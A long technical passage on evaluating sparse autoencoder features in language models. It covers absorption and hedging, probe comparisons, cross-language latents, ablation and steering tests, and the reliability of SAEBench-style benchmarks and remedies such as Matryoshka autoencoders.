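Sparsity can also favour giving a whole family of concepts one latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, an unreviewed preprint, calculate when this happens. Take a parent such as "fruit", with children "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child has the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where v is the shared parent direction, r_i is what distinguishes child i, and α is the size of the distinguishing part. All the vectors v and r_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If k children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, which is kv plus α times the sum of their r_i.

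The cost of a representation is its squared reconstruction error plus a price λ for each active latent. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the activation exactly, so they cost λk. A single parent latent with value k reconstructs kv and misses the distinguishing parts, which adds an error of α²k. Its total cost is α²k + λ. The parent is at least as cheap when

$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

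For α = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate child latents and 1.05 with the parent, so separate latents are better. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.50 with the children and 1.25 with the parent, so the parent is better. As k grows, the threshold falls towards α², which is 0.25 here. If only one child is present, the parent never gives a lower loss, so the argument does not apply to children that exclude one another, such as the possible first letters of a word.

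The researchers call this absorption. In the terms used here it is merging, because the children have no latents of their own.

The calculation compares two options. The researchers also consider a third, a parent latent combined with latents for some of the distinguishing parts, and show that it never beats both options at once. They do not consider a latent for each combination, such as "apple and pear". Such a latent would reconstruct the activation exactly with a loss of only λ, which is lower than for either option whenever two or more children are present. A wide autoencoder might have room for many of these, such as the latent for "blue square" in Leask and colleagues' example.

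In synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed threshold in all 30 settings. But the observed threshold came from comparing the losses of the same two options on each sample, so this agreement mostly checks the arithmetic. Training real Top-K autoencoders is a better test. The crossover was within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings, and all four exceptions had families with 16 children.

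### The tests on Pythia-160m

The researchers preregistered the measure and pass mark for a test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. For each of 50 noun families from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, they measured the share of examples with the same most active latent. The theory predicts that families with a higher threshold merge less, and the test required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower.

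The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.62, which is the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Two further tests, on Pythia-160m and the larger Pythia-410m, gave +0.12 and +0.49. The researchers attribute the positive result to family size, because in a small family one latent is more likely to rank first for many members by chance. Correcting for this brought the correlation close to zero, so the result no longer counts against the theory, but it doesn't support it either.

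They then developed a different measure on the same 50 families. It compares how closely decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the individual children. After choosing the measure, they fixed it and applied it to new families, with these results:

| Layer | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

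These are rank correlations with the predicted threshold, adjusted for family size. Groups of unrelated words produced weaker correlations. The agreement on new families is evidence that the measure picks up a repeatable pattern.

This is weaker evidence that the threshold explains merging. The researchers chose a different way of computing the shared direction at each layer, and the pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. They also estimated both the threshold and the new measure from activations for the same words. Families whose members differ widely will have a high estimated threshold, and their shared direction may also be hard to match, whatever the autoencoder does.

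Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging changes both directions in the same way, so we would expect a high similarity if hedging had occurred.

### Finding an over-broad latent

The place to start is with the false positives, broken down by group. For the mathematics latent they might look like this:

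| Group | Texts | Latent fires on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 250 | 70 | 0.28 |
| Accounting | 250 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Borrowed vocabulary | 250 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated text | 250 | 2 | 0.01 |

The mathematics latent fires on 70 physics texts, which the researcher should compare with the 180 on which it does not fire. If the 70 all contain derivations, the latent may stand for one concept, "text with derivations", that people divide between two subjects. The strength of the firings also helps identify the cause. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the latent would respond to f₂ alone with a value of only 0.23, compared with 0.97 for f₁. If the physics texts activate the mathematics latent weakly and mathematical texts activate it strongly, hedging is a plausible cause, and a higher cut-off would remove many of the false positives.

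Near-misses rarely reveal that a latent also fires on something unrelated, so the researcher should also label a random sample of its firings on ordinary text. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes an existing score for image models that needs no labels. A separate model converts the images that activate a latent into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between those vectors. A latent that fires on two unrelated things would score low, but one that fires on both mathematics and physics might not, because the two kinds of input are alike.

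The next check is to compare the latent's decoder direction with linear probes for several concepts. A latent that mixes mathematics and physics should be similar to both probes. But the probes may be similar to each other, in which case even a clean mathematics latent will resemble the physics probe. If m and q are the mathematics and physics probe directions, both of length 1, the researcher can remove the shared part by using

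$$q' = q - (q \cdot m)\, m.$$

A latent that points exactly along m has no similarity to q′, so a clear similarity suggests that the latent contains something specific to physics. The baseline is the cosine similarity between a random direction and a probe, which is typically about 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B.

Mencattini and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for synthetic data. They subtract each latent's highest squared cosine similarity with any true feature from 1, then average over latents. A latent aligned with one feature scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features scores 0.5. The hedged latent with direction 0.97f₁ + 0.23f₂ scores only 0.05, so mild hedging is easy to overlook. A child latent under full absorption also scores 0.5, but it has the parent's direction only in its decoder, whereas a merged latent has both concepts in its encoder and decoder.

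For real language models, Mencattini and colleagues worked out how any valid substitute for this score should change with L0 and reconstruction error. They then checked existing measures on public autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used measures clearly passed, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures.

Changing the autoencoder's width or L0 gives more direct evidence about the cause. If the mathematics latent stops firing on the 70 physics texts in a wider autoencoder, or in one with a higher L0, and a physics latent fires on them instead, the original autoencoder probably lacked the capacity to separate the two subjects. The researcher must also check recall, because a wider autoencoder can raise precision by splitting mathematics or absorbing part of it. Raising L0 too far can lower precision, as it did for the first-letter latents.

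If the two subjects share a feature at every width and L0, the network itself may combine them. A linear probe can show whether the activations distinguish the two subjects. The probe is trained to tell the 70 physics texts from similar mathematical ones, then tested on held-out texts.

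## Testing the feature on new domains and by intervention

The scores for the mathematics latent all come from the kinds of text that the researcher used to choose the latent and its threshold. On lecture transcripts or French textbooks, the same latent may fire far less often. Or it may fire on all of these texts but affect the model's output on only some of them. The researcher can check for the first problem by scoring the latent on new kinds of text, and for the second by intervening on the model.

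### Holding out a domain

The test on new texts has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled texts into domains, which can be sources, subtypes or languages. Each domain needs positives and negatives, so a subtype such as geometry needs some negatives set aside for it.
2. Choose the latent and its threshold using all the domains but one.
3. Freeze both, and score the latent on the domain left out.
4. Repeat for each domain, and report the separate scores as well as the average.

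If the researcher adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, the domain no longer counts as new. But the threshold may be the only reason recall is low. Suppose lecture transcripts activate the latent at half the usual strength. Many mathematical transcripts then fall below the threshold, even if the latent still ranks them above others. AUROC measures ranking without a threshold, so a high AUROC with low recall means a new threshold would help. If AUROC is also low, no threshold will help much.

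A linear probe trained on the same domains helps to interpret a drop. Suppose that on familiar domains the latent classifies 90% of texts correctly and the probe 96%. On a balanced set of transcripts, the results might be any of these:

| Latent | Original probe | New probe trained on transcripts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.94 | not needed | The latent misses part of the concept |
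| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.94 | The information lies along another direction in transcripts, or the original probe learned a correlate |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | The information is not linearly readable there, or the labels are wrong |

In the second case the label "mathematics" is still too broad for the latent, even though the probe did no better.

A probe can also fail because a domain combines familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies training data in which concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but 1 and 3 never occur together. If the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same activations, and a linear rule can't classify all the mixtures correctly. Probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on the new combination. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for a small set of active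 concepts on each input, succeeded. So the activations may still contain the information even when the latent and the probe both fail.

### The comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each prompt through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at its last token. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. The baselines were five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations, ranging from logistic regression (a standard linear probe) to small neural networks.

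To avoid favouring the latents by luck, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task. They then tested whether adding latent-based probes to the options improved the test score. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any of three harder training conditions, which should have suited them better because sparse probes memorize less. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are flipped, so for that condition they compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression.

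To test generalisation under distribution shift, the researchers trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples each. The alterations included translating the text, changing the form of names, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalised better on average. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

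Irrelevant latents explain little of the decline. For three of the tasks, the researchers had a language model rank the top eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant one raised AUROC on the altered examples by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the decline. The living room latent suggests a simpler cause, that even a relevant latent can be narrower than its description.

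Other latents did well on one corpus for the wrong reason. One separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Ordinary probes had the same weakness, which the researchers could detect by looking at the tokens that activated the probe most.

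Testing only the last token may have put latents at a disadvantage. On 60 of the datasets, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised the latents' win rate against last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which early advantages for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

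### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on one concept, whether a user's request has harmful intent. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless requests from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set used different collections, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful-looking requests harmless. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted ones.

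The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The reference probe's performance did not drop, so the shifted data contained the information. The autoencoder's reconstruction had already lost some of it before anyone selected latents. A probe trained on the reconstruction lost about 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data and 0.048 on shifted data, or 0.039 with the further-trained autoencoder.

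Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations. Even if the autoencoder were perfect, harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few concepts. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also have represented misleading correlates as well as the concept itself. Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in synthetic data, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

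The comparison was slightly unfair to the latents because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless requests contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and generalised worse. After this and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

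Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about autoencoders. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may depend on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

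A commenter in the same discussion suggested that a latent might represent the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the labelled one. The latent would then detect the labelled concept less well than the probe, but it might better predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. Comparing how well the latent and the probe predict refusal would test this.

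Marks's objection is a good reason not to reject autoencoders on the basis of this experiment, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that no single latent covered harmful intent as the datasets defined it. Someone who needs a detector for that concept should use the linear probe.

### Features across languages

The living room latent is tied to English, but some latents carry over between languages. Serbian allows a clean test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the latents active at the last token of the same sentence in each script. Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Same-sentence similarity rose from 0.50 in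 the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest. The test used only 30 sets of sentences.

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), compared the latents for 300 English sentences with those for their Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B. The average similarity was 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If both sets of latents are the same size, 0.39 means they share about 56% of their latents, and 0.13 means about 23%. Similarity was highest, at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

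Latents shared across languages do not always represent shared meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined latents active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. Many of the most consistent ones fired on full stops, colons or the verb introducing the answer. The comparison with unrelated sentences partly controls for this, because those sentences usually end in a full stop too.

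Karne's second study also tested individual latents. It selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content, such as "political leaders". It then measured how often they failed to fire on other versions of the sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
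| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The first two rows are low partly because Karne chose only latents that fired on close variants of those sentences. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. At layer 53, latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the words and meaning were identical. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of these forms in the training data, so latents may be least reliable on the kinds of text a model has seen least.

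Both studies looked only at the last token, so a latent counted as inactive on a sentence may have fired on an earlier token. Karne also notes that a more general latent may have fired instead. The similarity between scripts may also depend on how familiar each script is. By Karne's account, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-related features. Such romanised text is rare, whereas Serbians use both of their scripts every day.

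Other methods also find features shared across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in later layers. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active. These findings make it reasonable to try a latent selected in English on another language, especially in the middle layers, but its recall in that language has to be measured.

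### Ablation and steering as tests of scope

A latent can fire on every part of a concept without affecting the model's output on every part. To test for this, the researcher ablates the mathematics latent on texts from each branch and measures how much the model's answer to "Is this text mathematical?" changes. If the model relies on the latent for mathematics in general, the answer should change on algebra, geometry and statistics. Answers to unrelated questions, such as which language the text is in, should stay the same.

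Ablation can also test whether features work across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that removing only the multilingual features from two language models left classifiers for grammatical concepts performing near chance in every language tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that suppressing features shared by 15 languages made Llama 3.2 1B worse at predicting text in all 15 by similar amounts.

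Setting a latent to zero has no effect where it is already zero, so ablation cannot test the cases the latent misses. In steering, the researcher instead raises the latent on texts that do not activate it, then checks whether the output moves towards the concept and whether anything else changes. Very high values can push the activations outside the model's normal range, so it is better to start with values the latent takes naturally.

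Both tests need a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent study in which autoencoders with frozen random encoders or decoders edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a latent unless it works better than the same edit with random directions.

Hoang and colleagues also tested whether a latent has the same effect wherever it fires. They ablated the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents in Gemma-2-2B changed the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of latents involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, often varied along only a few directions. Latents involved in copying or in following rules given in the prompt mostly had effects with no such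 structure.

A latent can have varied effects without mixing concepts. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word will make a different word more likely in each prompt, even though its role is always the same. To test such a latent, the researcher should measure whether the model still copies correctly, not whether one particular word becomes more likely.

### Changing one attribute at a time

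RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Given "The city of Paris is located in the country of", the model should answer "France". When the researcher replaces selected latent values with those from the same prompt about Tokyo, the answer should change to "Japan". The same replacement should not change the model's answers about Paris's language and continent.

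If the country doesn't change, the selected latents do not control that attribute for Paris. If the language changes too, their effect may be too broad. But the model may also infer a city's language from its country, in which case the language change would result from a successful edit.

The test usually involves many latents. Hoang and colleagues used a version that automatically searches for the smallest sufficient set. For a city's country, the search selected 2,828 latents in a Top-K autoencoder and 12,900 in a standard one, out of about 65,000 in each. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.68 for changing the intended attribute and a combined score of 0.71 on a Gemma Scope autoencoder of similar width. The combined score barely varied between repeated runs.

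### Four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detection and intervention on the same concepts. They generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a set of grammar rules, with each sentence labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. They could also choose how strongly two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training sentences. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

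In the detection tests, linear probes matched the labels much more closely than single latents did. Most methods, including the probes, did worse once the correlation between two properties exceeded about 0.5. Most latents related to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Sparse probes kept improving noticeably until they could use at least 10 latents.

If most latents relate to one concept, we might expect that changing one would affect only that concept. To test this, the researchers chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as "positive" or "science". They set it to five times its highest value in the training data and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effects. If Δ_i(z) is the change in the log probability of value z when they steer with the latent for value i, then

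$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(z_i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_i(z_j)|},$$

where the sum covers the values of the other concepts. A related score, independence, compares the effect of a value's own latent with the effects that latents for other concepts have on that value.

Steering made the intended value more likely, but it also changed many unrelated ones. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.62, and average independence between 0.21 and 0.42, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation. A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so with eight other values, the average side effect would be half as large as the intended one. A few latents were much more selective, with scores above 1.

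Good detection scores therefore did not predict intervention without side effects. Correlated training data was not the main cause, because the side effects were similar at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. The side effects were predictable, however, in that steering with two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The latents that best detected a concept were not necessarily the ones used for steering, so the study does not show that steering with any particular good detector has side effects. Steering at five times a latent's normal maximum is also a severe test, although the researchers tried other strengths. The sentences were simpler than ordinary text, and the study measured effects on probes rather than on the model's writing. The probes seem sound, since each was accurate on its own concept and at chance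 on the others.

### When the two tests disagree

Suppose the mathematics latent fires on nearly all algebra texts, but ablating it leaves the model's answers unchanged. As in the absorption tests, other latents may supply the same information, or the model may already have copied it to another token. To check, the researcher can ablate the likely substitutes together, intervene at an earlier layer, and try other tasks that depend on mathematics. If the answers still don't change, the latent can still be a good detector of mathematics, but it probably doesn't contribute to how the model handles it.

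Conversely, a latent can produce a concept in the output but seldom fire on it in the input. Mueller and colleagues chose their steering latents by their effect on the output because earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept often differ from those that produce it. Paulo and colleagues' latent for words about reputation is probably one that produces its concept. Such a latent may be useful for steering, but if it seldom fires on the concept, the model must usually produce the concept by other means, and the latent's failure to fire is not evidence that the concept is absent.

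The tests can also agree on part of the concept and disagree on the rest. If ablation changes the answer on 80% of the algebra texts that activate the latent but on only 10% of the statistics texts that do, the latent may fire on mathematics in general while the model relies on it mainly for algebra. The researcher should report both ranges, because disabling the latent to stop the model doing mathematics would probably leave its ability to do statistics intact.

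## Comparing dictionaries and checking the scores

Every test so far has scored features from a single autoencoder. Another autoencoder trained on the same layer might have a mathematics latent that also covers statistics, or no mathematics latent at all, so the researcher also has to choose a dictionary, which is an autoencoder's full set of latents. Benchmarks rank dictionaries by their average scores, and designers of new autoencoders cite those scores as evidence of less splitting or absorption. Such a ranking is useful only if better latents score higher and the gap between two dictionaries is larger than the noise.

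### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) supplies artificial activations built from 16,384 true features in a 768-dimensional space. The most common feature occurs on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%, and an average input contains 34 features. Because there are far more features than dimensions, each feature overlaps with others, and its cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

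Two thirds of the features, 10,880 in all, belong to 128 family trees. Each tree starts from one root and branches three times, with four children per parent. A child can occur only when its parent does, two children of the same parent never occur together, and a child tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger. The recommended width is 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a language model probably has more concepts than any dictionary has latents. With fewer latents than features, some hedging is likely from the start.

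The benchmark compares a dictionary with the true features in two ways. The first pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the best total match, and averages the similarity of their directions:

$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |v_i \cdot f_j|,$$

where v_i is a latent's decoder direction, f_j is a true feature and d is the number of latents. The second is the F1 of each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. The two scores catch different faults. In the earlier two-feature example of full absorption, the parent latent has the right direction but an F1 of 0.89, while the child latent has an F1 of 1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its feature.

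The researchers trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. Four were the standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, selects its active latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and fits the next latent to the remainder.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents on both scores, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its F1 and direction match fell, which suggests it was exploiting accidental overlaps between features. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered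 precision.

Matryoshka autoencoders kept their lead when the researchers varied the correlations between features, how often features occur and the depth of the trees. But most of the features belong to trees, which suit the Matryoshka design because it is meant for general and specific concepts. The lead could be smaller on data with less hierarchy.

Linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favours the probes, which had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, while a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. Still, no autoencoder design recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was constructed as a direction. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the assumption that concepts are directions. The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion, but it cannot rule out that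 concepts with more complicated shapes cause further errors in a language model.

### Noise in repeated runs

SAEBench is the usual suite of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its evaluations. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation itself.

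If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level is

$$2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.776 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
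| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Older probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Older probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

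A lead of 0.02 is therefore well above the noise in the 113-dataset probing, but below the threshold of 0.035 in the older probing with one latent. Averaging n runs per dictionary lowers the threshold to t·s√(2/n), where t depends on n. This gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five (the audit's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its formula). In the older one-latent probing, the threshold falls to about 0.020 with three runs and 0.013 with five.

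These thresholds are minimums, because they cover only the noise in scoring a fixed dictionary. Two dictionaries trained with the same settings but different seeds also differ. A claim that one design beats another has to allow for both kinds of variation.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

The last two evaluations in the table set latents to zero. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It then zeroes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents that matter most to the probe for one class and checks whether that probe loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes.

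Chanin trained four very different dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training. Most scores rose, as expected. But SCR and TPP both fell when measured by switching off 500 latents, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK dictionaries even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

A second experiment used four Matryoshka variants that differed in one training setting, with three seeds each. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin divided the variation in scores into three parts: differences between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. In the experiment, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these measure reconstruction or the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three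 are probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

The variants may have been about equally good, in which case a metric that doesn't separate them isn't flawed. The reconstruction measures ranked them in the same order under every seed, so they differed in some respect, but perhaps not in the quality of their latents. Either way, someone who runs most of these metrics once on similar dictionaries will get a winner that depends largely on the seed. On nine metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This is consistent with noise, since a metric with no signal would do the same about 38% of the time.

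The metrics also gave different rankings. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 on the four very different dictionaries and only 0.08 on the four similar ones.

### Checking the scores against known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin built versions of probing, SCR and TPP for the synthetic features and applied them to 35 autoencoders of known quality.

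The standard TPP score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with direction match. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The audit recommends dropping both benchmarks, which is reasonable because they failed on a language model and on synthetic data for different reasons.

Probing did better, but it is only a partial guide to whether latents fire on the right inputs. With 16 latents, its correlation with direction match ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across concept types, while its correlation with firing F1 ranged from −0.22 to 0.51. A k-sparse probe fits its own threshold, so latents that fire too often barely lower its score. Probing scores also saturated early. On single features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

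Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Scores for probing and automated interpretability stayed the same within noise, while RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Absorption gives the child latent a mixed direction without changing when it fires, so probing and automated interpretability can't detect that part of the error.

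The validity results rest largely on one synthetic model. Across three variants of that model, with only five trained autoencoders each, the correlation with direction match ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 for SCR and from 0.00 to 1.00 for probing. The audit also left out SAEBench's absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality. The audit therefore gives no noise threshold for the score that matters most in judging the remedies for absorption.

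### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025. The design puts the latents in order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Training minimizes the total

$$\sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right),$$

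where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m is their sparsity penalty, which is zero in Top-K versions. The smallest dictionary has little room for specific concepts, so general ones tend to come first.

The parent and child example from the derivation of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the parent latent and the outer one has both. When parent and child occur together, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ, and the inner dictionary's squared error is 1 + δ², which increases with absorption. If the penalty is the plain sum of latent values, multiplied by a weight λ, the total loss is lowest at δ = λ, for λ up to 1. With a weight of 0.1, δ would be 0.1, while an ordinary autoencoder would reach δ = 1.

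That calculation holds the decoder directions fixed. If they can move, the inner dictionary can lower its loss by tilting towards the child, which is how the one-latent autoencoder hedges. The outer dictionary's separate latent for the child counteracts the tilt, but the inner loss still favours some mixing. Nesting therefore replaces some absorption with hedging.

Two recent studies compare Matryoshka autoencoders with other designs on language models. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In its main comparison, the Matryoshka design had the lowest absorption and splitting, but it was the only design whose reconstructions made the model's predictions worse. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) used about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small and found less absorption and splitting with the Matryoshka design than with Top-K at each of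 four L0 levels from 32 to 80.

The improvement is partial. Matryoshka autoencoders still showed soft absorption on image models, and their latents still became less sensitive as width increased.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Another remedy is to give each latent the same direction in its encoder and its decoder. In the derivation, absorption occurs only when the two directions differ, because the parent latent's encoder contains −δf₂ and its decoder does not. If the parent latent uses f₁ for both, its value on f₁ + f₂ is 1, and it fires whenever the parent concept is present.

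Tied weights still allow wrong solutions in this toy model. The directions (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 also reconstruct every input exactly. With them, the latent values add up to √2 whether the parent occurs alone or with the child, compared with 1 and 2 for the correct directions. The correct directions therefore have the lower penalty when

$$p_{10} + 2p_{11} < \sqrt{2}\,(p_{10} + p_{11}), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p_{10} > \sqrt{2}\, p_{11}.$$

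At the frequencies used before, the correct solution has the lower penalty, 0.30 compared with 0.35. It has the higher penalty when the child is present on most of the parent's occurrences.

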